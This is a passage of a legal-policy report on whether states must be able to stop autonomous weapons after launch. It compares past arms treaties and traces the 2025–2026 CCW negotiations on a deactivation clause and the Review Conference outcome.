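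The Lebanese sites came from reports of unexploded bomblets, so the sample missed places where every bomblet had exploded, and 10% is not a reliable average for the whole war. But the researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and counting them would have raised the rate. The ground was mostly hard and the bomblets well kept, both of which make duds less likely. At another site, at least 20 duds lay in a square 50 metres across. At a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit that square, and the researchers saw no sign of such a bombardment.

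The armies had learned very little about self-destruction from the trials. Norway fired 9,408 bomblets onto sand and gravel in 2006, and nearly all exploded on impact. The delay device detonated only 26 and failed to detonate another 9 that were armed. The argument for exempting the M85 rested on this device, yet it failed in 9 of 35 attempts, or about 26%. Without the device, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

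The other 95 duds had never armed, and the delay device cannot detonate an unarmed bomblet. The device is supposed to work when the normal firing sequence fails, but it depends on part of that sequence. An abort command that has to pass through faulty targeting software has the same weakness.

Proving a low failure rate also takes a great many trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester with no failures needs

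(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1%, that means 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if one fails. For the mine protocol's limit of one in a thousand, it means 2,995 without a failure. King and colleagues note that such testing would be prohibitively expensive for advanced munitions, which armies buy in small numbers.

Governments could also lower the reported failure rate by changing what counted as a failure. In 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol based on "dangerous" duds, meaning armed ones. In the researchers' example, 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed, so the failure rate is 7% but the dangerous dud rate is only 0.7%. Yet when Norwegian scientists put unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, about a fifth exploded. A government reporting on autonomous weapons could similarly count only the stop commands that reached the munition, which would leave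 out those blocked by jamming.

Soldiers may have been less careful with weapons advertised as reliable. Human Rights Watch wrote in a 2003 report on the Iraq war, quoted by King and colleagues, that the M85's low advertised failure rate had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with it.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans cluster munitions under all circumstances and does not use a failure rate. Its definition excludes a munition that meets all of five conditions. The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each of these must weigh more than 4 kg, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The M85 submunition does not qualify because it weighs 292 grams, is packed 49 to a shell and has a mechanical fuze.

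This exemption already concerns autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts munitions that find targets with sensors among the autonomous weapons now in service, and a submunition that detects and engages a single vehicle after release can fit that description. The negotiators accepted such weapons only with limits on number and target and two ways of disabling themselves, but did not require that anyone be able to recall them.

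### The duty to act in the 1971 agreement

The rules on mines and cluster munitions apply mainly before anyone uses the weapon. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) reproduces a treaty that also applies during an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it alongside their talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, because each feared that a malfunction or an unauthorised launch could start a war.

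Article 2 requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon is involved must also "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

Several features of this older duty would suit a duty to halt an autonomous weapon. It begins when detonation is only a possibility. The owner must act even if it is not at fault and does not know the cause, which matters if nobody can tell whether a navigation error or a false signal has sent a munition across a border. The duty also covers a weapon that the owner never meant to use, whatever the target.

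The agreement also has a large gap, because it does not require that a weapon be capable of being stopped. Article 1 requires each side to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use, but only "as it deems necessary". American ballistic missiles on alert carry no device for destroying them in flight, although test missiles do. Once such a missile has left its silo, making every effort to stop it may mean only giving a warning. A duty to stop such a weapon achieves little unless the state must also maintain the means to do so.

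Each side must notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or suffer interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also announce planned launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other side. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) added another channel.

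A warning under the Hague convention can wait until military needs allow it, and the mine protocol requires none if circumstances do not permit. Neither exception would be acceptable for a munition that is minutes from a neighbour's radar. The neighbour needs to know at once that the launch was a mistake, where the munition is heading and when its fuel will run out. A rule like Article 2 of the 1971 agreement would have required India to call Pakistan as soon as its BrahMos missile went astray in 2022. But that agreement covers only two states and their nuclear weapons, and other governments would need to know whom to call.

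### How the four treaties compare

| | Hague VIII (1907) | Amended mines protocol (1996) | Cluster convention (2008) | US–Soviet agreement (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Parties, if every state in the war is one | Parties, and all sides in an internal war on a party's territory | Parties, in peace and war | The United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia |
| What triggers the duty | Laying or firing the weapon; later, an end to surveillance | Using the mine; later, the end of hostilities | Joining the treaty | An incident that could lead to a detonation and nuclear war |
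| What they must do | Use weapons that go harmless; warn shipping | Meet the reliability figures or guard the mines; record and clear them | Give up banned munitions; destroy stocks; clear duds | Notify at once; make every effort to render the weapon harmless |
| How others can check | No procedure | Annual reports and conferences; consultation | Declarations and reports; meetings rule on missed deadlines | Consultation only |

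None of these texts lets foreign inspectors test whether a weapon actually deactivates. Two require states to punish individuals. The cluster convention requires penal sanctions for any activity it prohibits. The mines protocol requires states to prevent violations, train their forces, and punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. Giving a false reliability figure would not by itself make a manufacturer punishable under that last provision.

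The 1971 agreement is the closest match for case C, in which the munition is heading for a neighbouring state. The other three would add little once the munition was in the air. None of the four would require an operator with a working link to press the abort button in case A, the civilian airport. They cover weapons that have missed, outlived their purpose or gone off by accident, whereas this munition is operating as programmed.

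Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have used different precedents. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, along with bans on some weapons and positive obligations for the rest. It cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as precedents for the bans, partly because nobody can reliably control where the wind carries these agents. It also notes that the 1997 mine ban covers mines set off by a victim but not those a soldier detonates by remote control.

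These examples are good support for banning weapons that nobody can control, but weaker support for a duty to halt. They mainly concern which weapons a state must give up, and barely address the operator of a permitted weapon that escapes control. The study lists the ability to intervene after activation as one component of human control, but supports this mainly with statements of principle on AI. It does not discuss Hague VIII, the 1996 protocol or the 1971 agreement, which offer closer models.

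### Testing a weapon whose software changes

The mine protocol's percentages suit mechanical parts, which tend to fail one at a time. In a batch of 10,000 mines, a few will have a bad battery or a stuck switch. Munitions that run the same software share its faults. If an error disables the geographic boundary whenever the satellite signal jumps, an army could fly 299 trials under a steady signal without a failure and announce a failure rate below 1%. On the first day of enemy spoofing, all six munitions in a group might leave the permitted area together. The M85 trials on gravel misled armies in a similar way, but a software fault can make every munition fail despite a low failure rate in trials.

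Software updates are a further problem. A mine may deteriorate in storage, but its design stays the same, so old tests are still of some use. A new version of targeting software may recognise different objects or react differently to a lost link. If a treaty required 299 faultless trials for each version, an army that updated its munitions every month would have to fly 3,588 trials a year. It would probably turn to simulation, which can only test the conditions its designers thought to include.

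The ICRC holds that states must repeat their legal review of a weapon if a change in its functioning, for instance through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. This is a sensible minimum, but the review covers whether the weapon is lawful and does not set a number of trials. It is also difficult to apply to a weapon that keeps learning in service, because it may be unclear when one version ends and the next begins.

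The cluster convention relies partly on physical limits that are easy to verify. Anyone with access to a munition can count its submunitions and weigh them, and no software update will change the result. For a loitering munition, the equivalent would be a separate timer that cuts power to the fuze, or a fuel tank too small for the munition to reach the border. Inspectors could examine either one. They could also read the code that sets a geographic boundary, but the army could load different code the next day.

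The transition periods in the older treaties look too lenient for weapons that can be updated through software. The governments of 1907 and 1996 gave themselves years to replace or convert mines they had already stockpiled. An army whose munitions have a suitable radio and processor might add a stop command or a stricter boundary to its whole stock within weeks, so it would have a much weaker case for a nine-year delay.

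## What the draft rules on autonomous weapons say about stopping them

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group tried to agree on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain. It worked from a *rolling text*, a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. In the final week, delegations were still arguing about a clause on deactivating the weapon.

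### The deactivation clause of December 2025

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) lists five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control over LAWS. The fourth (Box III, paragraph 7(D)) is that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The clause creates a weak duty to keep the means of stopping a weapon. "Should" makes it a recommendation, whereas the same box prohibits using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. "Can be deactivated" describes an ability but does not oblige anyone to use it. If the operator in case A watches the munition dive on the civilian airport and does not press the abort button, the army has still followed the recommendation, because the operator could have stopped it.

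The words "and/or" in the clause let an army install a mechanism instead of giving a person control. The clause requires only deactivation to be timely, and it sets no deadline or minimum reliability for the mechanisms. A munition with no radio and a one-hour timer therefore satisfies the clause, even if it hits the airport before the timer runs out. The clause also doesn't require a backup, which the 1996 mines protocol requires for scattered mines.

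Three other measures limit the mission:

- Under 7(B), the people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- Under 7(C), the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Under 7(E), states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

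The box, the one-hour limit and the list of enemy radars fit these measures well. But paragraph 7 does not connect the limits to the means of stopping the weapon. A munition that leaves the box, as in cases B and C, has broken a limit. The operator may have a way to enforce that limit because of 7(D), but paragraph 7 does not require the operator to use it.

The text also doesn't require anyone to monitor the weapon while it operates. It recommends understandable interfaces, training and steps against automation bias, but these help only if an operator is at the screen. The wording is firmer about what happens after a mistake. States "must ensure" effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL. The army would therefore have to investigate why its munition hit the airport, but the text only recommends that it be able to prevent the strike.

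The rolling text also repeats that LAWS may be used only in accordance with IHL, including the rules on precautions, so the existing duty to cancel an attack still applies in case A. That duty does not cover the lone enemy radar outside the box in case B, and the text adds no duty that does.

### How the wording changed by September 2026

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft report that included a revised set of elements. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, summarised the measures of control listed in paragraph 36, which included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. By 1 September the chair had proposed further changes, and delegates were discussing a clause under which LAWS can be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner. The debate appears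 in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so the positions are more certain than the exact wording.

| | 18 December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Chair's proposal, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism, or both | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
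| Area and duration | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Number of strikes | Limited | Limited | Not mentioned |
| Changes to the mission | Not significantly by the weapon without human intervention | Only by a human | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorises it |

The new wording on stopping the weapon was better because a slow timer no longer clearly counted as a substitute for timely deactivation. But it still did not specify who or what had to neutralise the weapon, so an army could argue that a fast enough automatic mechanism was sufficient.

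Other limits became weaker. The July draft had already dropped the restriction on the kinds of objects that LAWS may attack. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments to restore it and to confine these weapons to military objectives by nature. The chair then proposed removing the limit on the number of strikes. Denmark welcomed this, but Norway, Nigeria and others wanted the limit back. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. If six munitions had to wait for approval after two strikes, somebody would have to look at the results before the third attacked the airport.

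Delegations also disagreed about who could change the mission. Belgium wanted to require approval from a human operating the system, because it feared that an employee of the manufacturer might approve a change. Israel proposed prohibiting only changes "in a way that would violate IHL". Under this wording, the munition in case B could have extended its own box to reach the enemy radar on the hill, since striking that radar is lawful. Israel's proposal would protect civilians as far as IHL does, but not the commander's authority over the mission.

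### Objections to the deactivation clause

The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It seems to have misread the phrase, which concerns how quickly someone can stop the weapon, not how long it may run. The American delegate proposed requiring measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a LAWS once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated.

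The wording comes from the mines protocol's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which the ICRC has also used as a model. The rule suits weapons that remain dangerous after a mission ends. It could apply after a ceasefire (case D), if the ceasefire has ended the military purpose of attacking the radar. It is of little use in case A, because the army still wants to destroy enemy radars when the munition picks the wrong radar.

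China wanted developers to build in "appropriate" deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". Its delegate pointed out that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose contact. That is a fair reason not to prescribe one technical solution, but "as needed" lets each government decide that a weapon needs no such capability. China also wanted to delete the limits on duration and area and keep only the limit on types of target.

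States also disagreed about whether the whole list of measures should be compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce the list with the words "can include, where appropriate". Australia could not accept wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh, Belgium and Pakistan wanted clear obligations, and Pakistan's delegate argued that states could not choose among the measures at their convenience. Norway read the chair's compromise as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

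The ICRC told the meeting that all the measures were necessary for every autonomous weapon, though their details would vary. It considered them already modest because they set no maximum area or duration. Its delegate explained that the word "can" in the clause on deactivation means users must be able to do what the clause describes, but need not do it. So even the clause's leading defender did not read it as an instruction to stop a weapon.

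The United States identified the weakness in this approach while discussing the neighbouring measure on limiting a weapon's effects. Its delegate said that "can" was not strong enough, because being able to limit the harm does not in itself satisfy the rules on attacks. People have to limit it when the rules require. The same reasoning applies to deactivation, and the United States partly accepted this in a further proposal.

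### Acting on a decision after launch

Ireland and others were concerned that a long time could pass between a person's decision and the weapon's strike. In response, the United States suggested adding measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". The measures would also include monitoring the weapon and intervening in its operation in other ways, as necessary under the rules on its use. The American delegate said the group had already accepted in its 2019 report that IHL could require intervention where feasible.

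This proposal came closest to a duty to halt of those made on 1 September. It covers both monitoring and calling off the strike. It would clearly apply in case A if the operator had a working link and enough time. But the United States counted only three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It left out intervention because it considered intervention sometimes infeasible. An army that had bought munitions without an abort command could excuse itself on the same grounds.

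Ireland's proposal, as other delegates quoted it, required people to judge whether the use of a LAWS was lawful and to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this would demand constant control, which a person cannot exercise over an air-defence weapon when threats arrive within seconds. Finland objected that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, but its delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence still could.

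Norway supported Ireland but amended its text to cover cases where changing circumstances require reassessment. It worried that the chair's version could suggest that a decision before activation was always enough, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care. It replied to Singapore that the proposal did not require constant direct control. Norway's delegate explained that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a particular moment, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon then.

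This answers Singapore convincingly, because for a ship's close-in weapon, Norway's wording would require only that the crew be able to turn automatic mode on or off when it chooses. Finland is right about the point of no return, but a duty to keep the means of stopping a weapon can end at that point. The weapon's onboard intelligence is no substitute for those means in case A, because the munition has already mistaken the airport's radar for a military one.

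Pakistan argued that requiring only care would be inadequate. If giving effect to a judgement meant only acting diligently, a careful commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. This is the right distinction for a duty to keep the means of stopping a weapon, since even the most attentive operator cannot recall a munition that has no receiver.

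Norway's text required people to retain the capacity to act on their judgement, but left the duty to use that capacity to other rules. It was firmer about the means of stopping a weapon than the American clause, which described the act of stopping but allowed exceptions where stopping was not feasible. A full duty to halt would have to require both the means and the act.

### What the adopted report contains

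On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and, according to that day's United Nations transcript, removed a paragraph on acquiring weapons. Under that paragraph in the December text, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that "shall" implied a treaty and was unacceptable to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. It matters for the duty to keep the means of stopping a weapon, because an army's choice of which munition to buy largely determines whether it will be able to stop it.

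The chair went through the measures of control, now in paragraph 37, and explained his changes without mentioning deactivation. He had split the measure on the chain of command in two and replaced "substantially" with "material" in the measure on mission parameters, now 37(d). Deactivation would then have followed as 37(e). The next day Türkiye referred to the measure on mission parameters as 36(d), so the list had moved from paragraph 37 to paragraph 36, but its order up to that measure was unchanged.

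The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. The recorded debates and the chair's later summary do not show whether the report kept the deactivation clause or how it was worded. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, the chair listed "relevant measures" of control among the agreed elements but did not name them. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

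These accounts do not show whether the clause survived, was weakened or was dropped, so they do not justify citing the report as proof that governments agreed autonomous weapons must be stoppable.

If the clause did survive, it would not by itself bind anyone. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood every "must" in the text as referring to obligations a particular state already had. It cited six paragraphs as examples of this wording, but not paragraph 36, which contains the measures of control. Türkiye did not claim that its list was complete, but the omission suggests that the measures were not phrased as obligations.

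Türkiye also understood the measure on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised. This reading is reasonable for a munition that changes course within its authorised area to avoid enemy fire, but it would not allow the munition to escape by flying across the border.

Türkiye was stating its own position, but many governments agreed that the group was not making law. Portugal and France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty. The ICRC said that the need for control over a weapon's effects followed from existing IHL. The main dispute is therefore about how much present law requires, and the elements do not resolve it. The group left what should follow to the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

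### Which law the weapon has to respect

The argument about stopping weapons depended partly on another paragraph, which set out the law that users must follow. Israel wanted that paragraph to mention only IHL. Bangladesh wanted a broader reference to international law, and named the rules on the use of force and on state responsibility. Pakistan also thought the rules on targeting did not cover every question about LAWS.

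The United States proposed the phrase "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and several delegations supported it. The chair's revised draft followed similar language in the CCW's preamble. He later described control and human judgement as required to comply with this body of law.

The difference matters for cases C and D. A duty to intervene only to uphold IHL would be a poor basis for turning a munition back from a neutral state's radar. The broader phrase should cover the law of neutrality, which applies because a war is going on. Australia also took the phrase to cover state responsibility, including the obligation to end a continuing violation. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the UN Charter's prohibition on using force, since that also applies in peacetime. A binding ceasefire might count too, but an order not to leave the box would not, because it is not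 international law.

### Weapons outside the characterisation

A duty that applies to LAWS also depends on what counts as one. Sari quotes the adopted characterisation in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). As before, a LAWS is a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, but the report adds the words "in a way that results in loss of life". The December characterisation had no such condition and expressly included LAWS used only to damage objects or cause injury.

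Israel and Greece had supported adding the words "with lethal force". According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 1 September, Belgium feared this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Denmark noted that the IHL rules on weapons do not use lethality as a criterion. Norway and Canada preferred "with force". The adopted text includes a phrase about loss of life, which was closer to what Israel and Greece wanted.

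Before the adoption, the chair read into the record an understanding that limited the damage. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, including the manner of engagement. The weapon's intended purpose does not matter. The radar-hunting munition therefore counts as a LAWS even if the radar is unattended, because its warhead could kill. On this reading, an army also cannot exempt the munition from the rules by having an operator approve each strike if the munition can strike without approval.

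The draft rules still do not cover weapons that cannot kill. Suppose the army instead releases an autonomous cyber weapon that disables enemy radars, and it spreads to the neighbouring state's air-defence network. Someone should stop it for much the same reasons as in case C, but a duty limited to LAWS might not apply.

A weapon whose users have picked the specific target, such as one convoy of tanks, is not a LAWS. Brazil and Norway wanted this exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement, but Israel thought the choice of target was what mattered. For a duty to halt, Brazil and Norway had the better argument, because if a bus joins the convoy after launch, the operator has as much reason to stop the missile as if the missile had found the convoy by itself.

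Sari raises another difficulty with "operating together", which replaced earlier wording about functional integration. Sari doubts the chair's claim that the two wordings mean the same thing, because under the new one, components can form part of an autonomous weapon without having been designed to work as one. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may strike, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. It may then be unclear who the operator is. The person controlling the munition may have lost contact with it, while a person controlling a sensor might still be able to prevent the strike by cutting off the sensor's data.

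### How the proposals compare

China had proposed a stricter approach in 2022, when it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon had five features: it was lethal, it operated without human control throughout the mission, nobody could terminate it once it had started, it killed indiscriminately, and it could evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the category includes hardly any weapon that an army would want. But China's description of acceptable weapons was more demanding, because humans had to be able to suspend them at any time. By September 2026, China was asking only for deactivation capabilities "as needed".

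In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles based on existing international humanitarian law. The articles listed mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as possible safeguards, and the same list later appeared in the rolling text. The American proposal of September 2026 to suspend or cancel engagements was closer to a duty to halt.

A mostly Latin American group of states instead proposed a sixth CCW protocol based on a requirement of meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign to which Human Rights Watch belongs, also wants a treaty on that basis. Supporters usually take "meaningful human control" to include an ability to intervene, but the requirement does not in itself specify when an operator should do so.

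| Proposal | Duty to halt | Duty to watch | Duty to keep the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | No | No | Recommended, but a built-in mechanism is enough |
| China, 2022 | No | No | Yes, for acceptable weapons |
| China, September 2026 | No | No | "As needed" |
| United States, September 2026 | Where feasible and necessary under the law | On the same conditions | Only by implication |
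| Norway, building on Ireland's text | Not stated | Implied where circumstances require reassessment | Yes |
| Pakistan, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| ICRC | Relies on the existing duty to cancel | As far as feasible, under existing law | Yes, or an effective built-in mechanism with a backup |
| Human Rights Watch, September 2026 | Not stated | Oversight by the chain of command | Yes |

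The ICRC proposed two additions to the July draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and the limit to military objectives by nature. Neither concerns what an operator must do after launch. The limit would rule out the civilian airport's radar as a target but allow the military radars in cases B, C and D.

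## Which treaty or forum could make the duty binding

The parties to the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, where they had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. They agreed to draft an instrument on LAWS but not to negotiate a treaty, and they left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### What the Review Conference decided

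Most governments wanted a binding new CCW protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had the most ambitious plan, asking for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested finishing in 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist.

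The United States wanted a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could easily revise such a text as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Russia resisted negotiations of any kind. On the first day it blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers, and it kept the European Union and other observers out. Delegates then met informally to bypass the Russian veto, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

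The mandate became weaker over the last two days. Løvold (2026) traces the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Under the draft at around 2 am on Saturday, the expert group was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30. The group is now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

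| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| American proposal | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group, whose first session starts on 1 March 2027, must also consider whether IHL needs codifying or developing. In its report, it must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This is some progress on the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but any one government can still block the recommendation.

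The conference also endorsed the elements the expert group agreed in September. 日本時事新聞 lists among them a measure to ensure, as far as feasible, that LAWS can be stopped or neutralised. If that summary is accurate, the deactivation clause remained through the last-minute changes, with the kind of exception the United States had wanted.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

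Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That conclusion fits Russia better than the United States, which had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text and got neither. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian account in which diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

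Support for a treaty was also weaker than the count of 98 suggests. In October, France and Germany joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). But Stanciuc reports that at the conference, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

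### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the conference that IHL already governs autonomous weapons. The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. It would largely leave each state to set its own controls in line with IHL.

There is a reasonable case for this view. The rules on attacks apply to every weapon, so they do not go out of date when the technology changes. In case A, they already oblige an attentive operator with a working link to call the munition off the civilian airport. A new rule written for today's loitering munitions might fit later weapons badly. Lawyers might also read a special duty for autonomous weapons as implying a lighter duty for other weapons. And an army that ignores Article 57 of AP I will probably also ignore a new protocol.

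According to Jurist, most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. For a duty to halt, the better reply is that supporters of existing law disagree about what it requires. Jensen thinks every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, while China wants deactivation capabilities only "as needed". An army deciding whether to buy a munition with no abort command therefore cannot get a clear answer from existing law. In case B, where the enemy radar stands alone outside the box, the duty to cancel an attack does not apply.

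If existing law did settle these questions, its supporters would give up little by putting the answers in a protocol. They could still fear that a foreign court would read the protocol more strictly than they do, or that a drafting mistake would take years to correct. These fears are good reasons to draft carefully, but they do not make existing law any clearer.

### The formal steps on each route

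A treaty binds only the states that accept it, whichever forum produces it. The forums differ mainly in who can block a text before states can accept it.

| Route | How states adopt the text | When it becomes binding | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CCW protocol | By consensus | Six months after 20 states accept it | Supporters of a treaty, and perhaps some major military powers |
| Treaty through the UN General Assembly | By majority or two-thirds vote | After the number of ratifications the treaty sets | Many supporters of a treaty, few major military powers |
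| Stand-alone treaty | By a rule the participants choose | As above | States that chose to take part |
| Amendment to AP I | By two-thirds, unless the conference chooses another rule | For each state that accepts the amendment | Some parties to AP I, but not the United States or Israel |
| Manuals, weapons reviews and custom | No vote | Manuals when a state issues them; custom once practice is general and states accept it as law | Each state for itself; eventually all states except persistent objectors |

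### A sixth CCW protocol

The expert group would have to recommend a protocol in 2028, and the parties would then have to adopt it. A majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, but Article 8 of the CCW requires states to adopt it the same way they adopted the convention itself in 1980, by consensus.

Ratification adds more delay. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, and it took effect in 1998. They adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003, and it took effect in 2006. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would bind its first members in about 2031.

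The main advantage of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that Russia, China, the United States, Israel and Ukraine all belong to it and would help write the rules. But they could allow a protocol to be adopted and then decline to join it. Of the CCW's 128 parties, 111 have joined its protocol on blinding laser weapons.

The new mandate's focus on IHL may also limit which duties to halt it covers. Case A fits easily. A duty to turn a munition back from a neighbour at peace (case C) would draw partly on the UN Charter, and a duty to respect the commander's box would draw on military orders. The group's authority to consider developing IHL may leave room for both, but Russia or the United States could object that they fall outside the mandate.

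### The General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution on LAWS by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject. The full Assembly votes separately on the committee's drafts, usually in December.

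Governments could vote for the resolution without accepting a treaty or a move to New York. It calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and Løvold mentions no requirement that the instrument be binding. Løvold also notes that the research group Automated Decision Research counts 130 states in favour of a treaty, which is a better guide than the vote to how many might support negotiations in New York.

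The General Assembly would first pass a resolution convening a conference and setting its terms. The conference would adopt a text, which states would then sign and ratify. The Arms Trade Treaty shows how going through the Assembly can overcome a blocked negotiation. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the treaty by consensus. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

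An Assembly treaty could also go beyond IHL and cover strikes on states at peace. Its likely weakness is that major military powers may not join. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came from a conference the Assembly convened.

### A treaty among willing states

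Governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN's forums. When the CCW's first review conference produced only the revised mines protocol in 1996, Canada invited other governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They adopted the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments adopted the resulting convention in Dublin in May 2008.

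Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster munitions process took. The seven states that wanted a protocol in 2027 could call a first meeting without anyone else's permission.

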